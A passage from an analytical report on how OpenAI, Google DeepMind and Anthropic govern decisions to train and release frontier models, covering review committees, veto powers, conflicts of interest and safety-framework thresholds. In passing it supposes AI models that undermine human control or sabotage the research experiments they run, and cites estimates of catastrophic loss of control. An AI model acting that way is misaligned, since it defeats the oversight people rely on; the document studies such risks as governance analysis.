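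He also advises the US government on technology and recuses himself there from matters involving OpenAI. This recusal protects the government's decisions from his ties to the company, but it leaves open whether he should step aside at OpenAI when the committee discusses something that affects the government, such as a defence contract.

Christiano's views make him an unusual choice for a company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three, stressing that these were subjective estimates. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that developers should slow down where necessary. He also asked outsiders to judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they could verify, and said that his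 joining was not an endorsement of its safety practices.

His appointment is evidence that the Foundation was willing to add a member who would be hard to dismiss as uninformed or complacent. But he is one of five members and will have to persuade at least two of the others to sway a vote.

### What the attorney-general agreements allow the committee to do

OpenAI finished restructuring its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, could have challenged the deal but agreed not to after OpenAI accepted a list of conditions. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the most detailed public account of the powers of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Delaware's statement has matching terms on the committee, according to Not For Private Gain.

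Descriptions of those powers vary. In a paper for the February 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the committee had the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could "request delays." According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (2026), the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models.

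The California agreement gives the committee much more power over releases than Kolter's word "request" suggests. The committee may require measures to reduce a risk, including halting a model's release, even if the model is within OpenAI's risk thresholds. This solves a problem that many review bodies face, because OpenAI's management cannot avoid a veto simply by raising the thresholds.

The agreement covers more than releases. The business must sign a contract with the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions relating to safety and security. The committee's remit includes safety practices in "model development and deployment." Training is part of development, so the approval right should cover a decision to train a dangerous model if that decision raises a safety issue.

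Deployment in the agreement probably includes internal use too. The agreement describes OpenAI's own practices, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework refers to agents "deployed only internally." That broader meaning fits the agreement better than the definition in California's AI law, which excludes internal use.

Only the power to halt a release is spelled out. The approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee was then approving training runs or internal use. The contract would answer this, but OpenAI has not published it. Not For Private Gain also notes that OpenAI has not explained what it counts as a safety and security decision. If management treats the start of a training run as an ordinary research decision, it may never ask the committee to approve it.

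### Who can overrule it

If the chief executive and the PBC's board released a model that the committee had halted, the PBC would breach the contract. The Foundation could then sue, or use its special stock to replace the PBC's directors. So within the business, the committee has the final say on a release.

The safety committee does not clearly have the final say within the Foundation. Its authority comes from a resolution that the Foundation's board passed in September 2024, and the board could weaken the committee by passing a new one. The California agreement requires the board to give the attorney general advance notice of any material change, but not to get the attorney general's consent. Whether the board could also reverse a single committee decision, without changing the committee's general authority, depends on the wording of the 2024 resolution, which is not public.

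The 2024 phrase "along with the full board" and the newspaper phrase "final decision" can both be accurate, because the first describes the committee's position within the nonprofit and the second its position relative to the company.

The agreement also protects safety decisions by limiting what directors may consider. The PBC's founding certificate must require its board to consider only OpenAI's mission on safety and security issues, not stockholders' financial interests, and the same rule applies to the committee. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, benefits all of humanity. This rule goes well beyond the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation's directors, who balance the mission against stockholders' interests. A violation would be hard to prove, though, because a director who wants to launch for commercial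 reasons can argue that delay would let a less careful rival get ahead.

### If OpenAI breaks the terms

California's attorney general can take a dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent. The attorney general reserved all his rights when he signed, and his decision not to oppose the restructuring depended on OpenAI having given his office accurate information.

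The agreement contains no fines or automatic consequences, and nothing comparable to NIH's power to suspend grants. A California official who learned that OpenAI had ignored the committee would have to sue and persuade a judge to order a remedy, and the model might have been on sale for months by then.

The agreement's terms apply only to the attorney general and the nonprofit. An employee or committee member who saw a violation could report it to the attorney general but would have no obvious right to enforce the agreement. The Foundation's board could enforce its own contract with the company, but most of its directors would be acting against a company whose board they also sit on.

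The attorneys general get some regular information. Senior people from the business must be available to California's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year. The agreement doesn't give the SSC its own regular meetings with the attorney general, which would be the most direct way for an official to learn that management had resisted a request.

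### Two boards with mostly the same directors

According to Not For Private Gain, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board in early September 2026, just before Christiano joined. Taylor chairs both boards. David Vélez and Robin Vince, the two directors OpenAI added in July, sit on both, and each runs a company that is a prominent OpenAI customer.

On paper, the overlap between the two boards matters little for safety decisions, since directors must consider only the mission in either role. It matters more when someone has to decide what counts as a safety decision. Suppose the committee wants three more weeks of testing, but the PBC's directors regard the launch date as a commercial question. The Foundation's directors could back the committee, but they are nearly the same people, so they would have to correct a judgement they had just made.

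Delaware and California both asked for a little more separation between the Foundation's board and the PBC's. Under the terms in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation needed at least two directors who were not on the PBC's board within a year, including the SSC's chair. Christiano's appointment met this requirement about seven weeks before the deadline. California's terms call for "at least one current" Foundation director, besides the chair, to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, this could mean someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not, although the two states probably wanted the same result.

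Directors who serve on both boards must also take annual training on their duties to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so the Foundation's directors learn how to oversee the business partly from one of its employees.

Kolter's observer seat is meant to stop the business from leaving him out of important discussions. He may attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees. He must receive everything its directors regularly get, and anything else they receive about AI safety and security. He can therefore hear the commercial arguments for a launch and learn what deadlines management has promised, which a safety committee might otherwise discover too late.

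But Kolter's right to information covers only what reaches the PBC's board. If engineers find a problem and their managers do not tell the directors, this right would not help him learn about it, and he would have to rely on the SSC's own briefings and its contact with safety staff.

### A new model on its way through both bodies

Suppose OpenAI plans a model that it expects to reach the High level in cybersecurity, with some chance of reaching Critical. The framework does not require the SAG or the SSC to approve the model before training starts. If forecasts suggest that the model might pose a severe risk during development, staff choose a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and run the framework's tests on it.

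The results go to the SAG in a Capabilities Report. They show hacking ability close to the Critical threshold, so the group asks for a deep dive in which human experts try to use the model to break into well-defended systems. If the model is Critical, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The 2025 text does not specify those safeguards, because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached the threshold. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classified a model as Critical for the first time, still under the 2025 framework.

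Here the experts rate the model High, so OpenAI needs strong security controls to prevent theft. Before using the model widely inside the company, it also needs safeguards against the model acting harmfully on its own. Staff describe these safeguards in a Safeguards Report, the SAG assesses the report, and management decides whether to go ahead. The SSC could probably insist on stricter conditions at this point, but only if somebody tells its members that internal use is about to begin.

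Before the public launch, the SAG recommends that only vetted security professionals have access to the strongest hacking features. Management rejects this as too restrictive and proposes relying on software that blocks dangerous requests. Management then briefs the SSC on the safety tests.

The committee's members learn about the disagreement if management mentions it, if they ask for the SAG's reasoning, or if a member of the safety staff raises it at one of their regular meetings. Suppose they ask for evidence that the blocking software works against skilled attackers. Gathering it takes ten days, so the launch is delayed without a formal order. If the evidence is poor, the committee can require the limited release that the SAG recommended or halt the launch.

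After release, the committee still receives reports on how people are using the model. The California agreement does not mention withdrawing a model that has already been released. The committee's power to require "mitigation measures" is broad enough to cover a withdrawal, but OpenAI would have much more reason to contest that order once customers were paying for the model.

### The six tests

| Test | Safety Advisory Group | Safety and Security Committee |
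|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Weak: members are company leaders who depend on management for their jobs | Mixed: members are Foundation directors, but the board can change who serves |
| Money and employment | Weak: all are employees | Fairly strong: none is an employee |
| Information | Strong access to test reports, with power to ask for more | Mixed: briefings from management, some direct contact with safety staff |
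| Power and override | Advisory on deployment | Veto over releases; the Foundation's board may be able to override it |
| Timing of review | During development for the riskiest models, before release for others | Certain only before major releases |
| Disclosure | OpenAI publishes test results and its reasons for deploying | Almost nothing about individual decisions |

The SSC's members are less secure than its formal powers. The California agreement names Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but does not guarantee that he will stay. The Foundation's board could choose another chair who is not a PBC director. Replacing a member does not obviously count as a change to the committee's authority, so the attorney general might not receive notice. The full board, which includes Altman, could therefore make the committee more agreeable by replacing members, without changing its powers.

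The committee is far more financially independent than the staff group. Altman was the only employee on either board in September 2026, so no SSC member depends on him for a salary. But the Foundation owns about a quarter of the company. That stake was worth some $130 billion at the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and Not For Private Gain valued it at close to $200 billion a year later. Because the stake funds the Foundation's charitable grants, a director could want OpenAI's products to sell well so that the Foundation can spend more on curing diseases. Rules against private financial interests would not cover that motive.

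The committee's main weakness is a lack of information. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help it oversee the business. Taylor testified in 2026 that the PBC was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization," even though the nonprofit's committee can veto the company's releases.

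OpenAI could fix the staffing problem without changing its structure. The business must give the Foundation the people and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The committee could use this right to get a few engineers to run tests for it. They would still be the company's employees unless the Foundation hired them itself, but they could examine raw results that the directors have no time to read. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who co-wrote the coalition's report, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

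Evidence that the committee uses its power emerged only because of a lawsuit. In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing confidentiality. In May 2026 he testified in the case that Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, had brought against Altman. He said the committee had formally requested two delays, had caused many others by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback.

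Kolter's testimony is better evidence than OpenAI's descriptions of the committee because it concerns actual launches and he gave it in court. It suggests that the informal power to ask for data may matter more from day to day than the veto. But outsiders do not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or whether they hurt the company. A lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for a delay that management badly wanted to avoid.

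The PBC must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and it had not published its first by September 2026. The California agreement does not require the report to list the committee's decisions. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to include those decisions and the terms of the committee's approval right. If those terms were public, an employee who saw a training run begin without the committee's approval could tell whether OpenAI had broken its contract.

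## Google DeepMind's councils and launch reviews

Google DeepMind is part of Google, whose parent is the listed company Alphabet. It has no oversight body like OpenAI's safety committee, which belongs to a nonprofit that can replace OpenAI's directors. Google's own managers and staff review DeepMind's models, and members of Alphabet's board join them only on an advisory council. DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent arrangement, and Google tried several outside panels that did not last.

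### Earlier attempts at outside oversight

Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014 and agreed to the founders' demand for an ethics board. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a magazine of The Economist, that a confidential agreement gave this board control of any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind might build. That control would cover the technology itself as well as its release. But Google never published the board's membership, so outsiders could not tell whether it was independent or even active.

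DeepMind's health division, which made software for British hospitals, had a more open arrangement. In 2016 it appointed a panel of unpaid outside reviewers, who published reports on its work in 2017 and 2018. They could investigate the division and criticise it freely, but they could not stop a project. They also had no say in Google's decision to absorb the division's main team into Google Health. Google announced the move in November 2018, and the panel came to an end.

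In March 2019 Google named eight outside experts to its next panel, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than two thousand employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Google dissolved the council after little more than a week, before it had met.

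DeepMind's leaders negotiated with Google for legal autonomy. They wanted a structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google refused, and the talks ended in 2021. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, in The Verge, reports that Google was covering DeepMind's large losses and wanted to earn money from its research. Because DeepMind relied on this funding, it was in a weak position to insist on independence.

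Google could end or refuse any of these arrangements on its own, and no outside official could object. OpenAI's agreement with California is stronger in this respect, because neither side can end it without the other's consent.

### Four internal bodies

Google has described four groups with some part in judging DeepMind's work.

| Body | Known members | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) | Two executives as co-chairs in April 2025 | Reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles |
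| AGI Safety Council | Led by co-founder Shane Legg in April 2025 | Analyses risks from AGI and recommends safety measures |
| Launch Review forum | Google has not named them in its account of the forum | Approves the release of models |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior Google managers and Alphabet directors | Advises the board and management on long-term questions |

*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the two safety councils as working closely together. It describes the AGI Safety Council as a source of recommendations and the RSC as an "internal review group" that also advises research and product teams. All four authors, including Legg, worked at DeepMind.

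Google (2025) gave a fuller account of the RSC in a submission to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The council first reviews early ethics and safety assessments of a model's new capabilities so that it can give the developers feedback while they are still working. Later it reviews the results of assurance evaluations, which test the model before release. Google wrote that the council's decisions "inform releases." That wording would allow management to release a model despite an unfavourable decision, and the submission does not mention a veto.

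The RSC's standard is also looser than a biosafety committee's. Google told the OECD that under its AI Principles it favours projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks." Reasonable people can disagree widely about that balance, and executives who believe in a product will tend to see large benefits. Google can also change the principles, as it did in February 2025 when it dropped its pledges not to build weapons or surveillance tools that break international norms.

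The Launch Review forum has the clearest power. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the forum "approves model releases," which implies that it can also refuse them. But the report does not explain who sits on the forum or whether a senior executive can overrule a rejection. Its passage on governance forums does not mention the RSC either. The RSC's decisions may go to the forum as evidence, or the forum may have taken over some of the RSC's work.

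The AGI Futures Council is the only one of the four that includes Alphabet directors. Its topics range from technical safety to scientific "moonshots" and international standards. It makes recommendations to management and to the board, so the directors on the council are partly advising themselves. The council may help directors understand the risks of AGI, but Google gives it no role in individual launches.

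### New people in charge

Two people central to this system in 2025 have changed jobs. Lila Ibrahim was DeepMind's chief operating officer when she co-chaired the RSC with Helen King, then senior director of responsibility. In January 2026 Ibrahim took the new post of chief AI readiness officer, according to Exame's *Progresso com responsabilidade* (2026). She now helps prepare governments and the public for more capable AI. It is unclear whether she still co-chairs the RSC.

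The larger change came in August. In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, and Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that Hassabis would become DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, now runs DeepMind and reports to Pichai. Hassabis gave up day-to-day responsibilities and now advises the people who run it. The announcement did not give him authority over releases as chair.

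Kavukcuoglu oversees frontier research, the development of Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and the Gemini app, which depends on those models. If the Launch Review forum reports to him, members who think a launch should be delayed would have to tell their own boss, who is responsible for that launch.

He also took over at a time of commercial pressure. In a profile of Ibrahim, Fortune (2026) described delayed models, prominent departures and reports of low morale. Pichai told staff that Google had to "accelerate all this work." Another Fortune (2026) article reported that employees in London wondered whether power was shifting to Google's headquarters in California. Such a shift would matter to safety review if decisions moved to California while the reviewers stayed in London.

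### What triggers a review

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out the rules for the most dangerous capabilities. The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026. It covers models that could help people carry out attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, commit cyberattacks or manipulate others on a large scale. It also covers models that could speed up AI research or act against their developers' intentions.

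A Critical Capability Level is a point at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for harm that is significant but less than severe. One of these concerns models with enough stealth and situational awareness to undermine human control. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to get some warning before a model reaches one.

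Google tests checkpoints during development. But the full assessment against these levels has to happen only before the model's first external release. The framework does not require anyone to approve a training run before it starts. After testing, the precautions depend on what the model can do and who will use it:

| What the assessment finds | To continue development | For internal use | For external release |
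|---|---|---|---|
| The model has reached no level | No extra precautions | No extra precautions | No extra precautions |
| It could help people cause harm | Adequate security against theft | Adequate security against theft | Security, plus safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable |
| It has reached a critical level for AI research | Adequate security against theft | Security, plus safeguards if the use is high-risk | Security, plus safeguards that make the remaining risk acceptable |

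A terrorist can't ask a model for help if only Google's engineers have access to it, so the main concern is security against theft. But a model that does AI research could cause trouble without any outside user, for instance by sabotaging the experiments it runs, so Google requires safeguards for high-risk internal uses of such a model. Internal uses with a lower rating can go ahead without them, so whoever rates a use determines whether safeguards are required.

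Google may also release a model to a small number of trusted testers without a full assessment if the "appropriate governance function" judges the remaining risk acceptable. Later versions of a released model need a new assessment only if they are meaningfully more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. These rules save time on minor updates, but they also let Google decide, before running a full assessment, whether one is necessary.

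When Google judges the risk of misuse, it may consider what rival models can do, reasoning that its own release adds little danger if a similarly capable model with few safeguards is already publicly available. OpenAI has a similar exception, but it must announce when it uses the exception and remain more protective than the rival. Google's passage on accepting risk includes neither condition.

### Who receives the finding

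Before releasing a model that has reached a critical level, Google needs a safety case, which is a written argument, supported by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its planned use. When the current framework describes how Google decides whether that argument is good enough, it refers to a governance function but does not name the RSC, the AGI Safety Council or the Launch Review forum.

The February 2025 version was more informative, naming the two DeepMind councils and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that would review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Legg's AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was applying the framework. On that reading, his council did more than make recommendations, although Google could choose a different body each time because the text said "such as" and "and/or".

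A researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, criticised the new text in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Its governance section states that Google has allocated responsibilities and procedures for escalating problems to more senior people, but it does not specify who makes which decision, who can block a deployment or what happens when teams disagree. The researcher otherwise judged the new version an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and stronger security.

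The wording may be vague because the company wanted it to fit several divisions. The document now refers to "Google" where earlier versions referred to "Google DeepMind." The vagueness is still a problem, because staff who believe that a manager skipped a required approval need to know whose approval the rules required.

### Gemini 3 on its way to release

Gemini 3 Pro is a useful example because Google has described several of the steps. Google released the model in November 2025 under version 3.0 of the framework, two months after publishing that version and before introducing tracked levels.

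If Google followed the procedure it had described to the OECD that April, the RSC saw early assessments of Gemini 3's new capabilities and gave the developers feedback. Google's safety and security teams also tested the model, in part by attacking it as a malicious user would. According to Google, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to the model, and Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode assessed it independently.

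Outside testers can give a review council information that does not come from the team that built the model. In its OECD submission, Google wrote that these testers design their own tests and that their results go periodically to the internal team and to governance groups. The governance groups may therefore learn of a problem that the developers missed. However, periodic reporting does not guarantee that results arrive before the launch decision, and Google chooses which testers to invite.

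Gemini 3 Pro tested below every critical level. The framework treated that risk as acceptable, so Google did not need a safety case. The Launch Review forum's approval was the last step for the model itself. Adding Gemini 3 to a product such as Search was a separate decision with its own review. Google published a report at launch with its test results and its reasons for judging the model safe to deploy.

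A higher score would have led to a longer process. If a future Gemini model passed the alert threshold for biological weapons, Google's staff would have to assess how close it was to the critical level, with help from inside and outside experts as needed, and prepare a response plan. If they concluded that the model was still far from the critical level and the risk was acceptable, the plan may include moving the alert threshold. That makes sense when a test has become too easy to be informative, but the company moving the threshold would also be the one that wants to release the model.

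If the experts conclude that the model has reached the critical level, Google can still develop it and use it internally as long as its security is adequate. Meanwhile, staff build safeguards, such as software that detects and blocks dangerous questions, and write the safety case. The Launch Review forum would most likely judge the safety case, since it approves releases. By then the model could already be in use and promised to customers, which would put the forum in the same position as Tarn's committee.

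### The responsibility team leaves DeepMind

Google has moved some of the people who produce the evidence its review bodies depend on. In late August 2026 Erin Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that a team of about 90 would leave DeepMind for Google's global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026) credits her with the story, which drew on an internal email. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) describes the move as part of a wider reorganisation in early September.

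The team tests models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies how chatbots affect their users. Some members feared that they would lose access to the Gemini developers' work and so would not know which questions to ask. According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which cites the Journal's report, several asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and managers refused. Google denied that the move would harm its safety programmes and said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products."

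In 2024 Google had moved people in the opposite direction for the opposite reason. It announced in *Building for our AI future* that it was transferring responsible-AI teams from its research division to DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled." The employees who objected in 2026 made much the same argument.

Global affairs had also housed an earlier review team, Responsible Innovation. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, a press report from early 2024, describes it as a small group that checked Google's projects against the AI Principles. The team lost its leader, and Google restructured it. A spokesperson said its work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details. This does not prove that the new arrangement will fail, but it makes Google's similar assurance in 2026 less persuasive.

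Moving testers to global affairs could make it easier for them to deliver bad results, because their promotions no longer depend on the executive in charge of Gemini. But their new managers also have a reason to dislike bad results, since they have to persuade governments that Google's products are safe. Even with an independent boss, testers can do little without access to the model.

Combining safety with public relations also had some precedent. When Ibrahim was chief operating officer, she oversaw ethics and responsibility along with communications, legal affairs and government relations, according to the Milken Institute's *Lila Ibrahim*. The greater change is probably that the team is now farther from the engineers. Google could reduce the harm from this by guaranteeing the team access to unreleased models and the right to send its findings straight to the Launch Review forum.

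### Alphabet's board and its founders

A safety committee of Alphabet's board could give the testers another place to take their findings, but Google's account of its governance forums does not include one. In 2024 the board recommended a vote against a proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of its audit and compliance committee, and stockholders rejected the proposal. The following year Alphabet agreed to create a separate risk and compliance committee to settle a lawsuit about its competition practices. That committee might consider whether Google is obeying AI safety laws, but this is a narrower task than deciding whether a lawful release is wise. Google has since signed the White House Accord of September 2026, which includes a term on board committees.

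Shareholders with unequal voting power would elect the directors on any such committee. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares ten and its Class C shares none. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of the Class B shares. Together they have held slightly more than half of the votes in recent years, although they own a much smaller share of the company's value. If they agree, they can elect the whole board, remove a director or defeat any stockholder proposal. Both also sit on the board.

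A director can therefore meet every stock-exchange test of independence and still owe their seat to Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. The founders' control could help safety in some circumstances. If the board delayed a valuable model and the share price fell, angry investors could not replace the directors without the founders' support. Page and Brin are rich enough to accept a delay and need not fear a hostile takeover.

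But nothing obliges them to use their votes this way. Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put the public's safety first only where this also serves stockholders. Brin has pushed for speed. In a memo to Gemini staff in February 2025, he recommended working about sixty hours a week and complained that Google's products had too many filters. He was writing about everyday restrictions on chatbots, and he could dislike those and still take biological weapons seriously. Even so, an executive who wanted to hold back a model would know that one of the two controlling stockholders favored speed.

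### The six tests

The RSC and the Launch Review forum have the most direct part in releases.

| Test | Responsibility and Safety Council | Launch Review forum |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Weak: an internal group whose known chairs were executives | Probably weak: it belongs to DeepMind, and its membership is unclear |
| Money and employment | Weak: the known chairs were employees | Probably weak, for the same reason |
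| Information | Fairly strong: it sees assessments during development and test results later | Unclear |
| Power and override | Its decisions "inform" releases | It approves releases, but it is unclear who can overrule it |
| Timing of review | During development and before release | Before release |
| Disclosure | No regular account of its decisions | Google publishes its reasons for releasing major models |

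No public document lists all the RSC's members, so an outsider may sit on it, but Google calls it internal and has not claimed that any member is independent. Adding two outsiders, the minimum for a biosafety committee, would not give them a majority on the RSC. They could, however, report what happened if management ignored the council, as long as their contracts allowed it.

Google's size makes the financial pressure a little less severe than at OpenAI. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it can afford to hold back a model for a few months, and the reviewers' salaries do not depend on the success of one launch. But many Google employees receive part of their pay in Alphabet stock, and a model that falls behind its rivals can weaken Search as well as the Gemini app.

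The report on Gemini 3 contained test results and an argument for release, which is more than OpenAI's board committee publishes about its own decisions, but readers cannot tell from it whether anyone on the RSC or the forum disagreed. The delays that Fortune described in 2026 are also hard to interpret, because a model can be late for technical reasons and Google does not publish a list of the launches its reviewers postponed.

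## Anthropic's scaling officer, board and Long-Term Benefit Trust

Unlike Google, Anthropic has explained who makes the final decision on a dangerous model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) make it together. A board of seven directors oversees them, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees own no Anthropic stock, has the most influence over who sits on that board. The Trust can change the people who run Anthropic, but with one exception it has no vote on what they do with a model.

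### The officer's job and stake

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) carries out Anthropic's safety framework. The ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect in July. Under it, the officer approves decisions to develop or deploy models and interprets unclear parts of the policy. The officer is also responsible for proposing changes to the policy, checking major contracts against it, securing enough resources for safety work and handling reports of violations.

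Both people known to have served as Anthropic's scaling officer are co-founders of the company. Sam McCandlish was the first, and Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, succeeded him in October 2024. The current policy does not name the officer, so someone else may have the job. If Kaplan still has it, he both approves models and helps lead the research that produces them.

Kaplan also has a large financial stake in Anthropic. He held about 242 million shares at the end of September 2026, including any stock options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November at $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At that price, his holding was worth about $20 billion. The founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, according to HeadTopics'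 *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a copy of a news report. The remaining fifth of his shares would be worth about $4 billion. A university's biosafety committee would have to exclude a member from reviewing a project in which they had a direct financial interest.

The policy has no rule on who appoints the RSO or who can dismiss them. A co-founder such as Kaplan is at least harder to remove than an ordinary employee. All seven co-founders belong to Founder LLC, which holds Anthropic's single Class F share. This share carries 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a majority of the seven decides how to cast them, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Kaplan and Amodei each have one vote in Founder LLC.

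### Who decides what

Anthropic publishes its main judgements about risk in Risk Reports every three to six months. The company's own experts draft each report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. Amodei and the RSO then read the draft and the criticisms, and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the company's plans can go ahead. The board and the Trust receive the report after that decision.

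| Decision | Who makes it | Part played by the board and the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Approving an ordinary Risk Report and the plans that depend on it | Chief executive and RSO | Both receive the report afterwards |
| Approving a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with other developers | Chief executive, RSO, board and Trust | Both must approve |
| Developing or deploying a particular model | RSO approves, on the basis of the risk assessments | No required vote |
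| Changing the policy | Chief executive and RSO propose, board approves | Anthropic consults the Trust |
| Choosing external reviewers | Anthropic | Anthropic consults the board, and the Trust must approve |

Because Amodei and the RSO decide together, either could presumably stop a plan by withholding approval. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree. The board could settle the matter, since it can dismiss Amodei as chief executive, but the RSO would first have to bypass him to bring the dispute to the board.

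The Trust gets a vote when a "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is an argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger, given the risks that other companies' models already pose. Any developer can make that argument about its own models, so it is sensible to require approval from people other than the executives who want to proceed.

This vote is the closest the Trust comes to a veto over a model. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. If the executives decide, they can avoid the vote by treating its role as minor. A Risk Report also covers all the company's public models at once, and the newest may have been on sale for months. The policy does not require Anthropic to withdraw a model if the Trust votes against the report.

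### The end of the promise to pause

The first version of the policy, from September 2023, was modeled on biosafety levels. Each AI Safety Level was a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place fast enough, it would pause the training of more powerful models.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, made the safeguards less specific but kept the "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards." However, an exception allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a rival had reached the same capability without equivalent protection. The board had approved Anthropic's tests in advance under the first version, but no longer did so because the company found that its most accurate tests changed too often for this to be practical.

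Version 3.0 ended the general promise on February 24, 2026. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations alone. It promises to delay development or deployment in only two situations:

- Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
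- There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures. Anthropic will then match those measures, and delay until it can.

A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the automation of AI research seems to be doubling the pace of progress.

Anthropic argued for the change on the grounds that the danger depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stopped while others continued with weak protections, those others would set the pace of development, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

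The reasoning is plausible for one company, but every developer can use it. If each waits for the others to commit first, none will stop, even if all would prefer to. The two conditions are also hard to meet. Several companies train models of similar capability, so clear evidence of a lead will be rare, and a single careless competitor can release Anthropic from the duty to match the others.

The new rule is also harder to enforce. To tell whether Anthropic was complying with the old one, an employee or outside critic needed to know only what its model could do and which safeguards were in place. Now they would also need to know what rivals are building in secret, which Anthropic judges for itself. An RSO who found the safeguards inadequate could once point to a rule that required a pause, but now usually has to persuade Amodei that a pause is wise.

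The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic could change the policy when the policy became inconvenient. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of the first version. For instance, it finished one round of tests three days late and left some basic techniques out of others. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work.

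The timing of the 2026 rewrite adds to the doubts. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. That is a fair reason to look for a better rule, but it also means Anthropic gave up its strictest promise just as it was becoming hard to show that its models were below the old thresholds.

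Anthropic can still pause whenever it thinks it should, as version 3.1 of its policy made explicit in April. On the day of the listing, Amodei went further and promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe," according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. That promise does not depend on competitors, but it appears in a public message, not in the policy. thezvi interprets the company's October filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but will not slow down unless the industry does.

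### A threshold that moved

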